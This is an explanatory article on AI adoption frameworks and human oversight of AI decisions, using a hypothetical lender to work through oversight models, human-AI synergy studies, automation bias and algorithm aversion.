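# AI adoption frameworks and what they assume about human oversight

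## What is an AI adoption framework, and what does it mean by human oversight?

An AI adoption framework is a structured account that either sets out how an organisation should choose, introduce, use and govern artificial intelligence, or tries to explain what leads organisations to do so. Frameworks of the first kind may be advisory or mandatory. Both kinds are about the deploying organisation, which uses an AI system in its own work, rather than the company that built the system. Examples include a hospital that buys software to read scans and a council that uses a chatbot to answer residents.

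Nearly all of these frameworks give people the job of checking the AI. Researchers can test the underlying assumption that people are able to do it.

A hypothetical lender that makes personal loans helps distinguish the terms. At first, a loan officer reads each application and decides whether to accept it. The lender then buys an AI system that reads the same file and recommends accepting or refusing, but the loan officer still makes the final decision.

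### Acceptance, adoption and use

In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) reviewed 197 scholarly articles and distinguished three things that people commonly call "adoption". Acceptance is an employee's willingness to use AI, which researchers usually measure by survey. Adoption is the decision to acquire a system and bring it into the work, including the budget and contracts. Use is how often and how intensively people then work with the system.

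Employees' willingness to use a tool and their organisation's adoption of it can easily occur without each other. Loan officers may want a tool that the lender never buys, or the lender may buy licences for everyone while the officers go on reading files as before. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite, 88% of the organisations that responded were using AI regularly in at least one business function, yet most firms were still running pilots.

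The lender can learn little about the quality of its decisions from how heavily its officers use the AI. Even if every officer liked the AI, opened it for every file and followed every recommendation, the lender might still turn away more good customers than before.

### Five families of framework

Academics develop acceptance theories mostly for other researchers and for managers, and nobody is required to follow these theories. The best-known is the Technology Acceptance Model, which explains people's intention to use a technology by how useful and easy to use they expect it to be.

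Consultancies and technology vendors write company playbooks and maturity models for executives. A playbook sets out steps to take, and a maturity model sorts organisations into stages, from first experiments to AI throughout the business. Google Cloud's AI Adoption Framework, for example, has phases that run from tactical through strategic to transformational. These documents bind a company only if its management adopts them, and their publishers often have something to sell the reader.

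Standards bodies and public agencies write risk-management standards and government guidance for the people responsible for risk and compliance in an organisation. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like most such documents, it is voluntary, but a customer can make a standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

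Legislatures write laws for both the builders and the users of AI. These laws bind the organisations they cover from the date their duties apply, with penalties for breaking them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the EU AI Act's requirement that companies building high-risk systems design them so that people can oversee them in use.

The newest family is guidance for AI agents. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. Governments and technology companies write this guidance for organisations that want to use agents, and so far it is mostly voluntary. Singapore's government published an early example, its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026.

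### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system, judging its outputs or actions, and correcting or stopping it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that someone must deliberately assign the job. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature on a form is not enough by itself. They also divide the work into several layers. At a lender, for example, a loan officer would correct individual decisions, an analyst would look for drift in the AI's recommendations over months, and a compliance officer would enforce the law.

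The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, name three models for a person's role in overseeing an AI system.

- With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. The lender has this arrangement as long as no applicant gets an answer until the loan officer has decided.
- With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The lender would have this if the AI sent out acceptances and refusals directly and the officer followed them on a screen, pulling out any that looked wrong.
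- With a human in command, people decide whether, when and how to use the AI at all. The lender's directors do this when they allow the AI for small loans, forbid it for mortgages, or switch it off.

One organisation can have all three at once. The phrase "human in the loop" is also older than its present use suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where the person had to prevent accidental harm; autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise grave actions; and machine learning, where people's corrections were used for further training. The loan officer may be filling all three of these roles when she clicks "refuse".

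Writers use these terms differently. In the guidelines' passage on *Human Agency and Oversight*, the expert group counted intervention during a system's design as "on the loop", but many later writers leave out the design stage. At a London conference in September 2026, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" for a person who signs off every binding action that an agent prepares, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' writing. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give people in command ultimate authority over the system, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is being in the loop by the definitions above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a different third term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives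 and review aggregate performance. So a company that promises to keep humans in command may mean a yearly decision by its board or a signature on every contract.

Choosing an oversight model involves trade-offs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates control in the loop as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that at high volume it turns into rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without really examining them. A person on the loop slows work less but has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. People who look only at totals learn late that the system has harmed someone. Kandikatla and Radeljić would choose by risk, with a person in the loop where the stakes are medium or high and on the loop where they are low. This is sensible, but it settles only where to place the person, not whether she can do anything useful from there.

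### What oversight is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what they want the person to do, which makes it impossible to judge whether the person has done it. The paper lists nine possible roles for the person, three of which matter most here.

The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors, which involves several tasks. The AI may be wrong, as when it misreads a payslip. It may be right about people in general but wrong about this applicant, who has a letter confirming a better-paid job from next month. Or its recommendations may fit the lender's past data but repeat a past injustice, for instance against people from one district. An officer can spot the misread payslip just by being careful, but spotting the injustice requires looking at many cases together, which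 an officer who reads one file at a time does not do.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price illustrate error correction with MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much reviewers helped, but a process that still gets 44% of accusations wrong is hardly a safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they count on people to catch its mistakes.

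A second purpose of human oversight is to protect the rights and dignity of the person the decision affects. According to the strong version of this argument, letting a machine decide something important in a person's life treats that person as an object, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price find more palatable, the human protects the applicant by hearing her out, considering her circumstances and giving reasons she can contest. A lender can check whether its officers do these things. Talking to an officer who can neither explain nor reverse a refusal does not protect the applicant's rights.

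The third purpose is to assign responsibility. A lender can fairly hold a loan officer to account for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, she may serve only to take the blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the people who designed, bought and installed it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

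Other roles on the list include slowing a process down, taking over in an emergency and preserving somebody's job. An overseer can succeed in one role and fail in another. A loan officer who never changes an outcome does not make decisions more accurate, but she may still give refused applicants an honest explanation. She could also serve as the person to blame for the lender's decisions without reading the files.

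### Working better together, or worse

Several terms describe how a person and an AI perform as a pair. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy asks for more: the pair must do better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. Complementarity means that the two have different strengths or make different errors, and it is what makes synergy possible. (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell use "augmentation" in another sense, for a way of organising work in which people stay closely involved. Work organised like that may or may not produce better results.)

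To illustrate the difference, suppose the lender has 100 past applications and knows the right answer for each. The loan officer alone gets 70 right, and the AI alone gets 80. Both are right on 58 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 34, of which the AI gets 22 right and the officer gets 12.

The pair's score now depends on how she settles the 34 disagreements. If she always defers to the AI, the pair scores 58 + 22 = 80, the same as the AI would have scored without her. If she always keeps to her own view, the pair scores 58 + 12 = 70, and the lender has wasted its money on the AI. If she tosses a coin each time, she gets about 17 of the 34 right, for a total of 75, which is augmentation without synergy. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 22 correctly, and if she settled them all correctly, the pair would score 92. The complementarity lies in the 12 cases where she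 is right and the AI is wrong. If the AI had been right in every disagreement, careful checking could not have raised the pair's score above the AI's own.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the AI Act's sense of the term as overtrust in AI outputs. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Here, the officer would have to accept the AI's answer in the 22 cases and keep their own in the 12, without being told which cases are which. On accuracy alone, always deferring to the AI beats the coin toss in this example, so "use your own judgement" is not necessarily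 good advice.

The arithmetic depends on the officer forming her own view before she sees the recommendation, but the EDPS warns that a system's suggestions can shape what people think their options are. A real lender also never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Four questions for any framework

1. Does the framework compare the person alone, the AI alone and both together? With only the first and the last of these figures, the lender in the example would see a rise from 70 to 75 and celebrate, unaware that the AI alone scores 80. Experiments have often found pairs that do worse than the better partner. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has EU institutions consider whether they periodically test how well their staff decide without the system.

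2. Does it deal with both too much and too little reliance? Training that warns officers only against trusting the AI may teach them to overrule it when it is right.

3. Does it secure the overseer's time, skill and authority? A right to overrule the AI can exist on paper alone. The EDPS describes how, between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment offices could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

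4. Does it check in use that oversight catches errors? The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, cannot settle this. If the loan officer overrules 2% of recommendations, the AI may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. One way to tell, which the EDPS includes in its checklist, is to slip known anomalies into the work and record how many the reviewers find.

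## When does a person working with an AI do better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools results from experiments measuring how well a person alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which supplied 370 separate results because many of them tested several set-ups or measured several outcomes.

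On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (augmentation), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (no synergy).

### What the 106 experiments found

Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured the size of errors or the quality of a piece of work. To make the results comparable, Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each one into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. For example, if the accuracy of loan officers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

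People working with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). That is a medium to large gain, equal to 6.4 points for the loan officers. But people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of -0.23 (interval -0.39 to -0.07). That is a loss of about 2.3 points for the loan officers, and it is unlikely to be due to chance.

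As the lender example showed, a person can do better than she would alone just by copying a more accurate AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why anyone would then keep a person in the process, legal and ethical reasons aside.

The results varied widely around these averages, and the most informative difference was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54).

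Two tasks from a single study illustrate the contrast. The researchers kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's, but their meta-analysis didn't measure that ability.

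The kind of task mattered too. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. In these tasks, the combination did worse than the better partner alone, with a g of -0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better, with a g of +0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Many companies sell features that show people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer as aids to oversight, but these made no significant difference to whether the combination beat the better partner.

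These findings have several limitations. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so the findings provide little evidence about other ways of sharing work. The participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and they mostly did tasks that researchers had set up. Statistical tests found no sign that journals had favoured studies with synergy, but did find signs that they had favoured studies with augmentation, so the 0.64 may be too high. The newest experiments date from mid-2023, before the current generation of language models.

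Another objection appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, where a referee argued that we keep people in high-stakes decisions because we fear rare and serious mistakes, which barely affect an average score. In the published paper, Vaccaro and her co-authors accept that a person who prevents such mistakes may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

### The condition for synergy

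A little algebra shows when a person can improve on a good AI. As in the earlier example, the lender's applications fall into four groups, depending on who would be right without hearing from the other: both (a share B of all cases), only the AI (A), only the person (P), or neither.

Now let s be the probability that the person keeps her own judgement when only she is right, and t the probability that she adopts the AI's advice when only the AI is right. Assume that the cases where both are right stay right, and that the cases where both are wrong stay wrong. Then:

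- the AI alone gets B + A right
- the person and the AI together get B + s·P + t·A right

The pair beats the AI alone only if s·P + t·A is larger than A, which is the same as:

**s·P > (1 − t)·A**

A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if she corrects its mistakes in more cases than she rejects its correct answers.

To beat the person alone as well, the pair needs t·A to exceed (1 − s)·P. If the AI alone does better than the person alone, meeting the condition in bold guarantees this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general result that also allows for people who reject an answer that both they and the AI got right.

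Suppose the lender's officer and AI are both right on 50% of applications, only the AI is right on 30%, and only the officer is right on 10%. The AI alone is 80% accurate and the officer alone 60%. When only she is right, she keeps her judgement 60% of the time (s = 0.6). When only the AI is right, she adopts its advice 70% of the time (t = 0.7). Together they get 50 + 6 + 21 = 77% right. She corrects the AI on 6% of applications but rejects its correct advice on 9%, so together they are 3 points less accurate than the AI alone.

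She could close the gap by adopting correct advice more than 80% of the time, or by keeping her own correct judgements more than 90% of the time. If she adopted correct advice only 65% of the time, the pair could not beat the AI even if she kept all her correct judgements.

Rearranging the condition gives s / (1 − t) > A / P. The left side is how often the officer stands by her answer when only she is right, divided by how often she does so when only the AI is right. Here that is 60% / 30%, or 2. The right side is 3, because the AI is the only one to be right three times as often as she is, so the condition is not met.

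In the earlier example of 100 applications, only the AI was right on 22 and only the officer was right on 12, a ratio of about 1.8. An officer with the same habits would have brought that pair's accuracy to 80.6%, just above the AI's 80%. So a pair can lose its synergy because the AI's lead has grown, even though the person's judgement is as good as before. This would produce the pattern in the meta-analysis even if weaker performers were no worse at deciding whom to trust.

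The same figures quantify the referee's objection. In every 100 applications, the officer prevents 6 mistakes and adds 9. If the mistakes she prevents cost the lender on average more than one and a half times as much as those she adds, she is worth having despite the lower accuracy. To judge this, the lender would need to know what its different errors cost, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

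### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and his co-authors checked their mathematics against seven medical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final decision. The paper reports how many cases fell into each combination of right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate s and t.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own correct judgement (s) | Adopted correct AI advice (t) |
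|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart rhythm, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

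Clinicians working with an AI did better than either alone in only three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was better than the clinicians, and the two together performed somewhere in between. Vaccaro et al. found the same pattern.

Campagner and colleagues blame the four failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. In those four studies, clinicians kept a correct judgement at least 85% of the time but adopted correct advice at most 41% of the time. In the knee study, they overruled the AI 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases, so they would have scored higher by following it more often. A hospital that accepted the "dominance trap" explanation might train its staff to challenge the AI more often,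 and so make the problem worse.

The procedure may partly explain the clinicians' reluctance, since people who have already committed to a diagnosis may be slow to drop it. The AI was also simulated in five of the seven studies. The two that used a real AI tool, on colorectal lesions and spinal fractures, had the highest adoption rates and the largest gains over the better partner. With so few studies, that may be a coincidence.

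### Why AI help did not help radiologists

In the clinical studies, each person saw the AI's answer after giving her own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment that varied what the person could see. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

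Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured each reading's accuracy by its agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that an ideal decision-maker who combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. So the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

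When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates towards them, closing about 18% of the usual gap, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent or when the radiologist was unsure. It fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident. These effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought readings 4% closer to the panel's opinion.

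The researchers trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same image. Loan officers could easily make the second mistake. An officer might mark an applicant down for a missed payment, then take the AI's recommendation to refuse the loan as confirmation. But the AI's recommendation may be based on the same missed payment, in which case she has counted it twice.

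*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of when AI advice helps people and when it impairs them. The answer depends partly on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's. In the model, people can double count the knowledge they share with the AI, which can make their decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only shrink the benefit of its help.

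Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to work out who should read each case, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Hospitals normally show the AI's prediction to the radiologist, but this was rarely the best choice. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would go to radiologists using AI, so better training might change this result.

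### Splitting cases instead of sharing them

An organisation can follow this advice by using the AI's confidence to decide who handles each case. Suppose the lender's 80% accurate AI is confident about 70 of every 100 applications and gets 64 of those right. On the other 30 it gets only 16 right, while the officer, reading them herself, gets 19 right. If the AI decides the 70 and the officer decides the 30, the lender gets 64 + 19 = 83 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 77 when the officer reviewed everything. She also reads less than a third of the files and never has to decide whether to trust the AI.

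*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which a split of this kind did well. Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements while seeing the probability of truth that GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, assigned to each one. Participants could look things up, and they earned more for accurate answers.

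Participants were right 73.5% of the time. Following GPT-4o on every statement would have scored 73.3%, so the people added almost nothing overall, though their effect again varied between statements. When GPT-4o put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, participants still got 62% right. When it gave a confident answer, they did worse than if they had agreed with it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o put the probability at 100% than when it put it at 50%.

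From these results, the researchers predicted how other arrangements would perform and then tested them on new participants. The predictions were:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its assessment | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its assessment | 75.1% |

In the second stage, every result came within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction. The two splits did about equally well, which means that most of the benefit came from sorting the statements and that showing people the AI's opinion on the hard ones added very little. The improvement over full automation was small, under 2 percentage points.

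For organisations that must have a person decide every case, the researchers found that showing people the AI's assessment was clearly better than hiding it. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as an exact probability.

Splitting has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show: nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident. In the lender's example, these include 6 errors. The officer will never see them, even if they fall mostly on applicants from one district. The method also needs accurate confidence scores, so that statements rated 80% are true 80% of the time. The researchers could adjust GPT-4o's scores because they had the right answer for every statement in their database. A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and its scores can become unreliable when the economy changes.

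An organisation can also divide work by subtask instead of by confidence, giving the AI one part of every task and the person another. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis tried a fixed division like this, and their results were inconclusive. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, says that companies gain more from redesigning the whole process than from handing out subtasks.

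### The Carnegie Mellon framework

The fullest recent proposal for such a redesign is *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Carnegie Mellon University. It starts from research on how groups of people think together, and divides that thinking into reasoning, memory and attention.

For reasoning, the AI checks for inconsistencies and identifies hidden assumptions, while people weigh competing values and answer for the decision. For memory, the AI stores and retrieves past cases, and people verify what it retrieves and add experience that nobody has written down. For attention, the AI scans large amounts of information without tiring, and people deal with anything unusual or ambiguous. People also decide who has authority over what and when a case should go to someone more senior.

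The group therefore advises organisations to define their goals and limits, build shared records, set rules for when people must question the AI, assign roles, and keep training and evaluating the team. Their example of assigning roles is a lender where the AI analyses the data and scores the risk, while loan officers decide borderline applications and explain decisions to customers. This resembles the split that worked for fact-checking, although the group's reasons concern empathy and accountability as much as accuracy.

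The paper contains no data of its own, and some of its advice goes further than the evidence it cites. The group says that teams do best when people actively question the AI's recommendations, and cites the meta-analysis for this, but Vaccaro and her co-authors did not list active questioning among the factors they coded. The group also recommends interfaces that display the AI's uncertainty and reasons, which made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. It names classification, prediction and diagnosis as the "sweet spot" for human-AI teams, but these are decision tasks, on which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

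Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories and early prototypes. An organisation can reasonably use their framework to decide what to try, as long as it then measures whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone.

### What happens as AI improves

The condition for synergy becomes harder to meet as the AI gets better. Suppose the lender upgrades to a system that is 93% accurate, while the officer stays at 60%. Both are now right on 57% of applications, only the AI is right on 36%, and only the officer on 3%. If she keeps the same habits (s = 0.6 and t = 0.7), the pair's accuracy rises from 77% to about 84%, but the pair is now 9 points behind the AI instead of 3. Even if she never gave up a correct judgement, she would have to adopt the AI's correct advice more than 11 times out of 12 to do better than the AI.

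The fact-checking study estimates this effect. The August 2026 version of the paper replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, and recalculates the best arrangement. The new arrangement still sends a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and is only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers assumed that participants would respond to a given level of AI confidence just as they had in 2024, rather than running a new experiment with people.

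There is otherwise little evidence on current models. The algorithm in the radiology experiment dates from 2019, and most of the systems in the seven clinical studies were simulated. None of these recent studies covers legal work, forecasting or writing, though the older experiments gave more reason for optimism about creation tasks such as writing. The pattern from the meta-analysis has held so far in medicine and fact-checking. People add most where they are at least as good as the AI, and such cases become rarer as the AI improves.

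But people's habits can change along with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Each radiologist's monthly workload almost doubled over the period, and patient mortality did not change.

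The study did not compare the radiologists alone, the AI alone and the two together, so it can't show whether the hospitals achieved synergy. The fall in rejections also doesn't show whether the radiologists improved. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would raise t. With twice as many scans to read, they may also have stopped looking for its mistakes, which would lower s. Either change would produce the same fall from 30% to 12%.

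## Can people tell when to trust an AI's output?

The radiologists came to rely on their AI more over time, but more reliance cannot produce synergy by itself. Suppose the lender's officer follows the AI in a fixed share f of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. She then adopts its correct advice with probability t = f and keeps her own correct judgement with probability s = 1 − f. The share of applications that the two get right together is:

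**B + (1 − f)·P + f·A**

This is a weighted average of the officer's accuracy alone (B + P) and the AI's (B + A). With the officer at 60% and the AI at 80%, following the AI half the time gives 70%, and no value of f gives more than 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that synergy could never happen if people and AI together always performed like an average of the two. Synergy requires a person to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so s + t must be greater than 1.

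Clinicians passed this test in all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The sum of their s and t ranged from 1.07 for knee injuries to 1.71 for spinal fractures. So people can tell to some extent when to trust an AI, but often not well enough to outperform it.

### Trust that tracks reliability

Engineers studied this problem long before today's AI systems. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help her reach her goals in an uncertain situation where she could lose something. Reliance is behavior, and it doesn't always match trust. One officer may trust an AI but be too busy to open it, while another may distrust it but follow it anyway because overruling it means filling in a form. A survey of how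 much employees trust an AI is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it.

Lee and See define calibration as the overall match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little reject help they could have used. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability.

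Suppose half of the lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the AI is correct for 95% of the salaried applicants and 65% of the self-employed. An officer who treats it as 80% reliable on every file has the average right, but she trusts it too little on salaried applicants and too much on self-employed ones.

Trust can also be more or less specific to a task or a time. One officer might judge the AI only as good or bad overall. Another might trust it to add up payslips but not to predict next year's income, and might trust it less in the months after a sharp rise in interest rates.

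To judge when to trust an AI's recommendations, a loan officer needs information about the system. Lee and See divide this information into the system's past performance, how it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. The officer gets a distorted view of past performance. She eventually sees the missed payments if the AI wrongly recommends accepting an applicant, but nobody finds out if it wrongly recommends a refusal, because the applicant never gets the loan. She could become steadily more suspicious of the AI's acceptances and never learn to question its refusals.

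The little evidence that Lee and See report suggests that choosing sceptical people as reviewers may make oversight worse. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances.

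### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. An officer makes an error of omission if she misses a forged payslip because the AI didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she refuses an application because the AI misread a genuine payslip and recommended refusal. The cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See use as an example, ran aground after an error of omission. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours.

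Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on overreliance on automation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). People monitored automation poorly mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners were prone to automation bias, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, gives the classic explanation of why monitoring is so hard. Citing laboratory research from 1950, Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, and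 then gives the operator what Bainbridge calls the impossible task of judging whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

That goes too far for a loan officer. The half-hour limit applies to people who watch a screen waiting for something to go wrong, which is closer to a human on the loop. An officer in the loop has a file to read, and she may know things about the applicant that the AI does not. But she shares the operators' problem that errors become rarer as the system improves. If she reviews 40 files a day, an AI that is 80% accurate gets about eight of them wrong daily, while one that is 99% accurate gets about one wrong every two and a half days.

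In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters each assess 44 job applications with help from an AI, and randomly varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to simply pick the candidate it recommended. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. Most of this effect came from the more experienced recruiters.

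An organisation that replaces its AI with a better one therefore can't assume that its staff will keep their old habits. A large enough improvement in the AI should outweigh any drop in their effort, so this isn't a good reason to buy worse AI. But a lender that upgrades should measure its officers' accuracy again with the new system.

The officer may also have good reason to put in less effort. If checking a file properly takes ten minutes and catches half of the AI's errors, she catches one error per 100 minutes of checking with the 80% accurate system, but only one per 33 hours or so with the 99% accurate system. Unless those errors are very expensive, her employer might not want her to check every file with equal care, and telling her to "stay vigilant" doesn't reduce the time it takes to catch one.

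In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews evidence about how people interact with algorithms and concludes that people cannot reliably do the checking that public policies assign to them. They can still do some useful checking, as the clinicians in the seven studies did in every case.

### Aversion and appreciation

People also reject good advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the source of that term, reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers and forecast past applicants' later success. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

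Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate 15 forecasts had been. These were the model's forecasts, their own, or both, and a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast that came close enough.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The algorithm was more accurate than people in all five of their studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it do better than a person.

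*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across six experiments, on tasks such as forecasting the popularity of songs, people followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Other researchers who were asked to predict this result expected algorithm aversion.

The two sets of experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst and his co-authors found aversion mainly in people who had just watched the algorithm make mistakes. Their participants also had to choose one forecast outright, in most studies either the algorithm's or their own. Logg and her co-authors mostly compared an algorithm's advice with advice from other people, gave no record of its errors, and let participants move their estimates part of the way towards it. The preference for algorithms weakened when people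 had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters, who relied on the advice less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

A loan officer might accept the AI's recommendations too easily in her first week, then ignore them for a month after one embarrassing mistake. The professionals' reluctance to rely on AI also fits the clinical studies, where doctors often rejected correct advice.

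More recent evidence suggests that aversion can wear off. The radiologists who accepted more of the AI's flags each year must have seen many of its mistakes. They may also have seen it find blood clots they had missed, although the study can't confirm this.

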